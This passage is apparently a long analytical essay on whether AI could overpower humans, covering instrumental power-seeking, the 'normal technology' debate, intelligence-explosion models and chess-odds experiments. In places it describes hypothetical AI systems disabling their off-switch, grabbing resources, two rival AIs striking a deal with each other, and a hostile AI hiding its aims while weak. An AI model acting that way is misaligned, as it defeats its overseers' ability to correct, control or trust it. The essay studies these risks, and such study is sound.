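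LeCun and Zador's best evidence comes from differences between males and females of the same species. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear ranking, while the males often fight for dominance. Male orangutans sometimes fight over females, but the females do not seek dominance. Nobody thinks the males are much cleverer than the females, so something other than intelligence must explain the fighting, and LeCun and Zador suggest testosterone. They say that a machine that never had to survive in the wild would have no survival instinct, and that its intelligence could serve whatever goals people set for it.

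But a machine could seek power without any wish to dominate. Russell's coffee-fetching machine had a reason to disable its off-switch without any instinct for survival, and the same reasoning applies to resources. Suppose a system always picks whichever available action best serves its goal. Call the actions open to it now A, and the actions open to it with more money and computing power B. Since B includes everything in A,

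best result from B ≥ best result from A.

This inequality holds for any goal, so extra resources never make a goal harder to achieve, and they usually help if they aren't too hard to get. Staying switched on is useful for a similar reason. If there is a 10% chance that somebody will shut the system down before it finishes, its chance of success cannot exceed 90% until it removes that risk.

Scarce resources can create conflict between goals that look compatible. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but each project might fail for lack of energy, so the two people have a reason to fight over it.

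Grace doubts that real machines would behave like this. The argument applies to a system that ranks every option by a single standard and always takes the best. No physical system can do that, because the calculations are too large. Real systems fall somewhere between that ideal and a thermostat. A slightly better thermostat might also open and close the windows, but only a system close to the ideal would build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

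Useful machines might stay far from the ideal of single-minded goal pursuit. Grace describes a robot that runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could keep a house tidy, but it would not look for new ways to do so, and nothing in its design would push it to become more single-minded. Buyers might prefer such a machine, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

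How far into the future a goal extends also matters. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game should not spend that time raising money to improve their play. People plan years ahead but rarely a century ahead, so companies have little reason to train machines that care about the distant future.

I think these objections hold for machines that do one familiar job, but are weaker for the AI agents that companies most want. An agent running a long project has to find another way when its first plan fails, which it can't do by reflex. A short deadline gives less protection than it seems to, because an agent with a week to finish a task still does better if nobody switches it off that week. Grace herself says that humans are far from the ideal but already close enough to it to be alarming.

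LeCun and Zador are also not quite right that machines escape selection, because companies keep the models that customers like and retire the others. Butler made a similar point when he wrote that usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. This selection is more like dog breeding than the evolution of apes, and most dogs are docile. But it favours anything that keeps customers, which might include flattering them or becoming hard to replace.

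### Should we compare AI with people, or with people who have AI?

A machine that did seek power would have to take it from people who also use AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, emphasize this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do it.

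Narayanan and Kapoor say that the danger depends on power, that human power comes from technology, and that AI is one more technology that adds to what people can do. They therefore compare AI with people using AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent.

In Grace's example from art, an AI agent that made pictures in 2022 would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but hardly faster than a human of 2022 who had image-generating software. An agent would still have some advantages over a person with a tool, because it could keep the final purpose in view at every step and would lose no time passing work back and forth. Grace expects the lost time to matter mostly for small, quick tasks, since people will take the trouble to use a tool when a task matters more, such as finding a calculator when making a large purchase.

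Chess is a difficult case for this view. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever the program recommends. The pair then matches the program in ability, but the program chooses every move. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few important tasks to be like chess, and predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

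The Knight First Amendment Institute essay breaks the feared outcome into two causal steps:

capability → power → loss of control.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely. They would try to keep capability from turning into power by limiting what capable systems can reach and do. For instance, a company can give a system access only to the files its task requires. In their account, people who worry about superintelligence have little hope of stopping capable systems from gaining power. Those people focus on alignment, which means trying to make sure that even a very powerful AI would not act against human interests, so that its power does not lead to a loss of human control.

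Separating capability from power improves on versions of the second species argument that treat them as the same thing. But in practice, people often give a system power because it is capable. An operator who finds that an AI runs the electricity grid better than the staff do has a reason to let it run more of the grid.

Narayanan and Kapoor had objected that intelligence is not well defined, especially between species, and can't be measured on a single scale. Later in 2025, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replied to them. It came from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, which had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and soon far surpasses people. The reply cites a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues that uses the same reasoning to argue that no "super-sized machine" could ever be larger than a human. One could raise similar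 puzzles about size, such as whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, whether a hot-air balloon has a negative size if we go by weight, or whether a person standing on a train is larger than the train. A jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Similarly, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even if it may be meaningless to ask whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

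The parody is a fair answer to the claim that "more intelligent than humans" has no meaning. But it doesn't rebut the claim about power, since a pilot decides where a jumbo jet goes even though the jet is far larger than the pilot.

The reply also denies that the best humans mark the limit of what is possible. The most talented person in a city of a million will usually surpass the most talented person in a village of 100, and better tools let people do better still. It compares treating today's record as a final limit to seeing that the fastest human can run 25 miles an hour and concluding that this is the speed of light.

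A more serious problem is that people with AI are stronger than AI alone only if their AI is on their side. The AI Futures Project describes a scenario in which the United States and China each rely on an AI to defend them against the other, and the two AIs make a deal with each other. The project agrees that monitoring and restricted access are valuable while AI is close to human level. But it thinks that using them against a far more capable system would be like using ordinary computer security against a hostile intelligence service. Spy agencies need good computer security, but they also have to worry about whether their own staff are working for the enemy.

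Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that the reply mostly failed to address their argument. They had never said that evolution fixed a limit on human ability. In their view, human ability grows with tools, so advances in AI can make people more capable as well as AI. They also deny that an AI could overcome the limits on its power by improving its own design, since many of those limits are external, such as regulations and the slow habits of organisations. In a footnote, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

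The two groups then wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. Some signatories still expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, and the others still expected gradual growth. In 2026, *ai is not normal technology*, a forum post by someone outside both groups, repeated many of the AI Futures Project's points with another year of evidence.

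Much of this dispute depends on whether AI tools stay reliable as they become more capable. If they do, Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is the right one, and gorillas are a poor model for our situation because they never had humans working for them. If the tools become less reliable, people can't count on AI to make up the difference in ability.

### What a machine inherits

Gorillas could not read human books, but a large language model is trained on much of what people have written. If human power comes from ability combined with accumulated culture, this training gives AI a large advantage. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at using humanity's accumulated information.

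But some of that stock is not in writing. Grace points out that people also learn by copying one another's habits and inherit objects with knowledge built into them. A factory's owner benefits from its designers' thinking, even if the owner can't explain it and no one wrote it down. An AI could learn from such sources too, but only if people gave it access to them.

A hospital warning system shows how written records can mislead. The software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, it seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to use whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so it was partly predicting cases that doctors had already identified. The tool was much simpler than a language model,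 but any system that learns from records can make this kind of mistake if the records don't include why people acted as they did.

AI can learn through practice what writing leaves out, though this may be slow. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades, because a crash is much worse than a lost game. The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so learning to drive can't inherently require decades. This understates the practice a little, since the teenagers have already spent some 16 years learning to see and move. Machines need more examples than people do, but may come to need fewer.

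An AI system cannot gain legal standing through reading or practice. Grace notes that a person's power depends on whether others employ them, pay them and listen to them, and on whether they are a citizen. AI systems generally cannot own property or make contracts in their own name, and what they earn goes to their owners. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports on campaigners' call for a ban on legal personhood for AI systems. Such a ban would be an obstacle, but an AI could get round it if one person or company were willing to sign contracts on its behalf.

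An AI also can't easily inherit people's trust. Grace argues that people have a reason to avoid relying on even a perfectly safe AI, because they have no good way to check that it is safe. How far this holds people back is disputed. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making. AI as Normal Technology cites an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Both figures are now old, and a doctor who asks for a second opinion still makes the decision, which takes less trust than letting the AI treat the patient.

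Machines' clearest advantage over any earlier species is in copying. A bow-maker needs years to train a pupil, and the pupil may never be as good. A trained model is a file of numbers, and every copy has all of its skills as soon as it starts running. In the simple model of how small groups lose skills, the loss happens because most copies are worse than the original. If copying is exact, skills don't decay, so machines need only one stored file to preserve a skill, while humans needed a large group.

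Exact copying does not improve a skill, however. In the model, improvement comes from the few learners who do better than the person they copied, and identical copies that learn nothing new do not vary. They also share weaknesses, so a trick that fools one is likely to fool the rest. Developers can get around this lack of variation by giving copies different work and training a new version on the best results, which is not a way a surgeon can pass on 20 years of practice. But this works only where developers can get the results, and hospitals and companies often have legal or commercial reasons to keep theirs private.

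## How could AI become much smarter than people?

Exact copying keeps a machine's skills from decaying, but the second species argument depends on machines becoming much smarter than people. Ngo considers how developers could achieve this by building better systems, running them faster, or running many copies that work together. The gap could grow quickly if AI also took over AI research.

### Better, faster and more numerous

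A better system can solve problems that a person would not solve in any amount of time. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal, and a data centre has neither limit. Machines also seem able to learn much more efficiently than they do now. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite estimates that the brain performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second, which comes to 10²⁴ over 30 years, or about a billion seconds. By early 2025, companies were training their largest models with close to 10²⁶ operations, about a hundred times as many, and the models still failed at things most adults do easily. If developers found a way of learning as efficient as a person's, they could build far more capable systems with the same computers. The brain estimates could be badly wrong, though, because nobody knows which details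 of a nerve cell matter.

Speed is a simpler advantage. A nerve cell fires a few hundred times a second at most, while a chip switches billions of times. An AI that thought 30 times as fast as a person would do a month's thinking in a day. It would still have to wait for a crop to grow or a patient to recover.

Many copies are possible because training a model takes far more computing than running it. Computers that train a model with 10²⁶ operations over 100 days could then run nearly 12,000 copies of it, if each copy needed as much computation as the brain estimate. The copies could share everything they wrote and might have the same aims, which would spare them much of the bargaining that slows human organisations. But numbers can't always make up for a lack of quality. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a close game over the internet against more than 50,000 people,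 who voted on each move.

### Good's loop, with numbers

I. J. Good thought that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Many people now call this recursive self-improvement. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some writers use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for research that no longer involves people.

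Good was too quick to say "unquestionably". Better AI adds to the research effort, but researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. If it takes six, they need three months. Discoveries get harder in both cases, and progress speeds up only if the work needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the workforce.

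A formula from the economics of innovation makes this exact. Let A be the quality of AI software and L the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of A = c · L^λ · A^(−β).

The constant c sets the starting speed. The exponent β says how much harder each improvement is than the last, and λ says how much extra effort helps. Doubling the number of researchers often less than doubles progress, for instance because two teams try the same idea. As long as people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, L rises in proportion to A, and the formula becomes

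growth rate of A = c · A^(λ − β).

Growth now speeds up only if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is above 1.

Suppose that β is 1, λ is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 4 months. Each doubling then takes 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, times as long as the one before, so the first three take 4, 3.5 and 3.0 months. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 4/(1 − 0.87), or about 31 months, at which point A becomes infinite in the model. If λ is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and progress keeps slowing down.

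Even in the slower case, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle, AI could far surpass people within seven years. Software becomes about a thousand times better after ten doublings, which take 81 months if λ is 0.8 and 23 months if it is 1.2.

The value of r determines whether growth in the model runs away, but not when. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is again 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and growth runs away only after about 60 months.

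### Why infinity never arrives

No real quantity becomes infinite in 31 months, so the formula must stop holding at some point. A given set of computers can run only a finite number of programs, and one must be the best. As software approaches the limit set by that best program, further research achieves less, and r falls towards zero. Nobody knows where the limit lies. If r drops below 1 soon after AI reaches human level, the explosion will be small. Eth and Davidson see no good reason for the limit to lie just above the human level, since people are only the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science.

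The formula also assumes that every improvement helps with the next one immediately. In the example where λ is 1.2, the 22nd doubling takes less than a week and the 36th less than a day. Today it can take months to train a large model, and nobody can use its improved abilities until training has produced them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time taken by each loop rapidly approaches zero. If that time stays fixed, growth can still be faster than exponential.

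Developers could use some of each improvement to shorten the next training run. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 0.9 times as long as the last, Eth and Davidson calculate that any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each takes 0.75 times as long, they would fit into eight months. But efficiency used to shorten a run can't also improve the model, so r has to be high enough for both. Runs also can't shrink to nothing, because people or machines still have to test the resulting models.

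Another problem is that AI may speed up only part of the work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider a system whose efficiency depends on two processes. Suppose each uses half of the computing power. If AI makes one of them need almost no computing power but can't improve the other, the whole system becomes only about twice as efficient. The resulting spurt of growth would end unless AI also learned to improve the second process.

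### How much harder does each discovery get?

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how many times software efficiency has doubled with how many times human research effort has doubled. The research group Epoch AI did this for several kinds of software, and Eth and Davidson report its central estimates.

| Software | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
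| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Image recognition is the field most relevant to modern AI, but its estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch measured research effort crudely, by counting the people who had published papers in the field. Its figure for reinforcement learning is about the data that systems need, while the argument is mainly about computing power.

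Eth and Davidson raise the estimate to between 1 and 4, mainly because efficiency figures miss improvements that let AI do entirely new things. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of computers and the loop they consider would not. They put the chance of a software explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI has fully automated the research, that the stock of hardware stays fixed and that society does not slow the process. The adjustments rest more on judgement than on measurement, and 1 falls well inside the final range, so the data leave open whether growth would speed up.

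The philosopher David Thorstad argued in his 2024 paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion needs strong evidence, and that good ideas become harder to find. One of his examples is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By 2014, keeping up that pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

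That example is less damaging to the explosion hypothesis than it sounds. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so r is roughly 5, far above 1. Eth and Davidson cite similar figures for computer hardware and conclude, surprisingly, that software may have improved about as readily. Discoveries can get much harder and still be easy enough to keep the loop going. But chips also need factories, so a high r for chips wouldn't by itself let AI improve them within months.

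Thorstad's other main point is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the things that produce it. Chess programs, for example, gain roughly the same number of rating points each time their computing power doubles. AI models seem to follow a similar pattern. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale, and find that a model gains about 6.5 points each time its training computation increases 2.7-fold. If better software counts the same as more computation, software that is a thousand times better would add about 45 points. That is less than three times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and its later Claude Opus 4.8. Test results could therefore rise much more gradually than software improves, although nobody knows what a further 45 points would mean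 in practice.

In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet objected more broadly. He argued that a mind's abilities depend on its body, surroundings and culture, so improving the brain alone soon stops helping. In his view, no person has ever designed something more intelligent than themselves, and doing so would take a whole civilisation. He added that science already improves itself, since discoveries give scientists better instruments, yet it advances at a fairly steady pace even though the number of scientists has grown enormously.

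Chollet is right that brains need culture, but AI systems can already draw on much of what people have written. His comparison with science also leaves out how slowly scientific discoveries lead to more scientists. Physicists take some 25 years to raise and educate, and a discovery in physics doesn't double their number. But a discovery that makes AI software twice as efficient to run would double the number of AI systems doing research as soon as somebody installed it.

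Vinding objects that computers come from an entire economy of mines, chip factories, power stations and specialists, so better software would improve only one part of what is needed to make the next generation of computers. He also points out that the world economy grew fastest in the 1960s, before most of today's computing existed. The software loop avoids the need for new mines and factories by using existing computers, but computing power is then the most obvious thing that could run short.

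### A million researchers and the same computers

AI researchers mostly find out whether an idea works by training models and comparing the results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent only about 10% of its research computing on the final training of models, and the rest on experiments and other preparatory work. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more computers, they would have to share the existing ones, and most would spend their time waiting or thinking about ideas they could not test.

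Eth and Davidson suggest several ways round this. Better software reduces the computation each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. AI systems doing research would supply enough labour to check every design for mistakes before running it and to stop each experiment as soon as the answer was clear. They could also concentrate on methods that need little computation, such as writing better instructions for existing models.

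Some evidence suggests that such workarounds would not be enough. Gundlach and colleagues, in a 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Part of the progress may therefore have depended on bigger computers. In the extreme case, better algorithms would help only up to a limit set by the available computers, and further research would achieve nothing until somebody built more. But perhaps researchers found methods suited to large computers because they expected to have them, and would have found different methods if they had expected no growth in computing.

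Direct evidence on whether labour can replace experiments is inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing power to see which limits progress. Companies have little reason to run such an expensive trial, though a cheaper version could use AI agents in place of staff.

In practice, companies would probably keep buying computers. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) also model the rest of the economy, where higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to runaway growth within six years. Including hardware makes this feedback loop stronger, but also gives it more ways to fail. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 data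 centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

### Is AI research speeding up yet?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic said that AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI said in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.

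Both companies were measuring themselves. Each company gains customers and investors if its AI looks capable, though a high figure can also bring regulators.

It is also hard to work out how much AI speeds up research from the share of the work it does. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The speedup would be smaller if AI took on tasks whose results nobody had been waiting for, and larger if AI also helped people with the other 74%.

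Other figures show how heavily researchers now use AI. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from near zero in February to roughly $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise in late July came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from which Cunningham and colleagues take several figures, reports that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code is not necessarily better, and high spending on AI doesn't prove that it was useful. A comparison of research decisions is more informative. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models.

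People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the main evidence on productivity still comes from asking people. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff estimated about a fourfold gain.

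Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to test whether the loop already sustains itself. They set r at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. In their model, a 1% increase in software efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch index by about 0.065 points. To keep growth from slowing, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1%, so a full point must raise it by at least about 15%.

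Cunningham and colleagues then estimated how much each point has raised researchers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If AI made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over that span, each point added about 9%, since 16 successive increases of 9% multiply productivity by roughly four. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a ninefold increase in productivity. They conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but seems to be getting stronger.

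That conclusion is reasonable but sensitive to the estimates used. One estimate they list is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, below 9%. On the other hand, they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and research needs more than staff. METR, where two of the authors work, describes the calibration as "very loose" and says that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

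Their result also doesn't contradict Eth and Davidson, who ask what would happen once AI did all the research. People still do much of it, so an improvement in AI raises the total effort by less than it would then. The present pace is therefore a poor guide to that later stage. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares self-improvement to an epidemic and derives a reproduction number, which is above 1 when each round of improvement leads to a larger one. Just as an epidemic can grow before anyone notices it, the number could pass 1 before progress visibly sped up. Progress could also be rapid for other reasons, such as more spending, while the number was still below 1.

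In late September 2026, a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published a paper warning governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. According to GovAI's summary, only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and automation could add the equivalent of millions. Adding that many researchers would suddenly speed up progress, whatever the value of r. A thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 32 times as fast if λ were 0.5 and they had enough computers for their experiments.

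The paper is more cautious than the headlines about it. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, says the authors consider an intelligence explosion uncertain and think limited hardware, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent it. The authors who work for companies signed in a personal capacity. They can see things inside their companies that outsiders can't, but their published case rests partly on the same company figures, so it doesn't independently confirm those figures.

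Forecasters disagree too. In a survey METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that by 2029 a combined measure of computing power and software efficiency would be growing three times as fast. The median among people with a strong forecasting record was 8%. Clark has since estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help. His forecast doesn't conflict with either survey figure, because an AI could build its own successor without doing so any faster than people had.

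AI could also surpass people without an intelligence explosion. The computation used to train AI has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, and software efficiency has grown about threefold a year. Together, they multiply effective computation by 12 to 15 each year, although limits on electricity and funding may prevent this from continuing. An intelligence explosion would mainly leave people less time to notice what was happening and respond.

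Faster research might not make AI smarter at everything. Cunningham and colleagues expect any early acceleration to be concentrated in programming, mathematics and other work where a computer can check the answer. A system can attempt a million proofs and learn immediately which ones hold, but a negotiator may wait years to find out whether a treaty worked. The second species argument depends on general intelligence, so a machine much better than people only at mathematics and programming would not be enough. Such a machine might broaden its abilities if it discovered how to learn from far fewer examples, because it could then improve at work that offers little practice.

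## How much control would a large advantage in intelligence buy?

If a machine with general intelligence became much cleverer than any person, its advantage would vary from task to task, because some tasks have little headroom. Headroom is how far it is possible to surpass the best humans at a task. Noughts and crosses has none, since an attentive adult can always avoid losing, however intelligent the opponent.

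### Forks, fuel and contests

Grace sorts tasks by how much room for improvement they seem to have. In some, people already get close to the best possible result. A modern gas-fired power station turns about 60% of the energy in its fuel into electricity, so no design could get twice as much from the same gas. In others, a better design may exist but would add little. Grace estimates that forks, for example, are already 95% as good as they can be. A machine might improve them faster than human designers do, but it could make them only slightly better.

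Complex tasks can also leave little room for improvement, because each further gain soon takes far more calculation or information than the last. A driver who has to visit 20 towns and return home can choose among about 1.2 billion billion routes, counting each route and its reverse as one. Adding four towns multiplies the number of routes by over 250,000, so a computer would have to be that many times as fast to check them all in the same time. But mathematicians have found methods that solve much larger problems without checking every route, so a task that is too large for brute calculation may still be solvable with a better method.

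Grace expects plenty of room to improve on human performance where people use clumsy methods. People can keep only a few digits in their heads, so one could have predicted that calculators would beat them at arithmetic. She says she seems to use her intuitions about water when she thinks about the economy. A mind with intuitions made for economics might do much better.

Contests also have headroom, because the winner only has to be better than the opponent. A side with a 55% chance of winning each round wins a best-of-101 match about 84% of the time. Grace adds that such gains can cancel out. If prosecutors and defence lawyers both get brilliant AI help, verdicts may not change much. This is reassuring only when both sides have such help. The second species argument is about who prevails when people and machines have different goals, so headroom in contests matters far more to it than headroom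 in forks.

### Foresight and steering

In a contest it helps to know what will happen next, but some things are nearly impossible to foresee. The weather is a chaotic system, which means that two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different outcomes. Suppose a forecaster measures today's weather with an error e, the error doubles in every period of length T, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches L. The forecast then lasts for

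T × log₂(L / e).

If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, instruments 1,000 times as exact would extend the forecast by about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Adding another 20 days would take instruments a million times as exact as the original ones. Real weather is harder to predict than this, because errors about small features such as single storm clouds double within hours and then spread. Grace thinks AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people can. Greater intelligence might improve the calculations, but somebody would still have to build the instruments and place them around the world.

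Influencing a system need not require long-range prediction. Nobody can say which way an upright broom will fall if left alone, but with practice most people can balance one on their palm by watching it and moving their hand. If they correct each error before it doubles, the broom never tips far. The sensitivity that ruins forecasts helps here, because a small early push has a large effect later. A machine that could not predict next year's politics might still steer them by responding to events every day.

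But to steer in this way, the machine would need constant access and accurate information. In an essay in The New Atlantis, Elkus recalls that Uber and Lyft drivers worked together to raise fares by tricking the software that managed them. The software continually adjusted prices to the conditions it measured, and the drivers controlled some of those conditions. A much smarter system might notice the trick, but the drivers might then find another.

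### Chess without a queen

Chess is a good place to measure how far better thinking can make up for fewer resources, because players assign numbers to both skill and pieces. Ratings measure skill, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%, counting a draw as half a win. Grandmasters are usually rated above 2500, and the best chess programs, or engines, about 3500. To even up a game, the stronger side can give odds by starting without one or more pieces.

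In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal reports playing the engine Stockfish with various handicaps. With a rating of about 1100, titotal had roughly one chance in 1.3 million of winning on equal terms. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without a rook, it won nearly all of them, and titotal needed about 50 games to win one. A rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had usually made up most of its material deficit.

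titotal's method at queen odds was to exchange pieces at every opportunity. On the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine points, titotal started with 39 points against 30. Once all the bishops and knights had gone, the count was 27 against 18. The lead had grown from 30% to 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left with which to set traps.

Stockfish was a poor choice for testing the limits of skill, however, because it picks its moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply as well as possible. Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, explains that an engine that starts a piece down plays worse if it looks too far ahead, because it calculates that every move loses and picks the one that would last longest against another engine. Kaufman, a grandmaster, helps to run versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero that volunteers have adapted for odds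 games. They tested these versions against programs that imitate human grandmasters, and limited how many positions the engine examined before each move so that it would still try moves that a person was likely to answer badly.

The special training made a large difference. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) says that ordinary versions played worse the more pieces they lacked, and seemed to play as if missing bishops were still on the board. In March 2024, an early version without a knight lost a match to the grandmaster David Navara. That December, a specially trained version beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). The table shows these matches and two sets of rook-odds results from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

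| Piece missing | Opponents | Human's thinking time | Engine's wins | Draws | Engine's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara | Short | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | Short | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 | 11 | 9 |
| Rook | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 | 8 | 5 |

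More thinking time helped the humans a lot. When the engine started without a rook, it performed about 600 rating points worse at the longer of the two time limits. Its operators estimate that in slow games, a player rated about 2400 would break even against it with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight.

A chess engine that starts without its queen usually loses to a strong player who has a few minutes to think. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, Kaufman estimated that a human with three to five minutes would need a rating of about 2350 to break even. Without the handicap, the rating formula would give such a player about one point in 1,000 games against Stockfish, although human and engine ratings are not strictly on the same scale. Kaufman thought a human with only one minute for the whole game would need to be at the level of Hikaru Nakamura, one of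 the world's best at fast chess, to break even.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge with a slightly smaller handicap, in which the engine gave up its queen and the human gave up a knight. Several grandmasters tried to finish ahead in games with three minutes a side, usually plus one second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20 to 14, after losing more games than he won on his first day.

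Winning with extra material takes accuracy as well as time. In Jerusalem, players beat the engine when it started without a rook only if a computer check rated their play at least 97% accurate, and some who scored 90% to 92% lost. Extra material is also worth less to weaker players, because they soon lose it by mistake. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman says that a knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. If people had more soldiers and factories than a machine, the value of that advantage would likewise depend on how well they used it.

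With a large enough advantage in pieces, even a near-beginner can beat the engine. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played about 15 normal games of chess reported beating it after nine failed attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The post argues that online results probably make the engine look better than it is, because people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder setting, and many copy the engine's fast pace. The Jerusalem event is better evidence because it offered prize money and guarded against cheating.

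Some differences between chess and a struggle with a rogue AI favour the AI, and others favour humans. titotal points out that the real world has secrets, new technology and betrayal, which chess lacks and which help the cleverer party. One of titotal's readers objected that a hostile AI would not announce itself while it was weak, so people might not know that a contest had begun. However, the organisers of odds games ban engine help. A player with an extra knight and an engine as strong as the opponent would hardly ever lose, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that we should compare AI with people who have AI.

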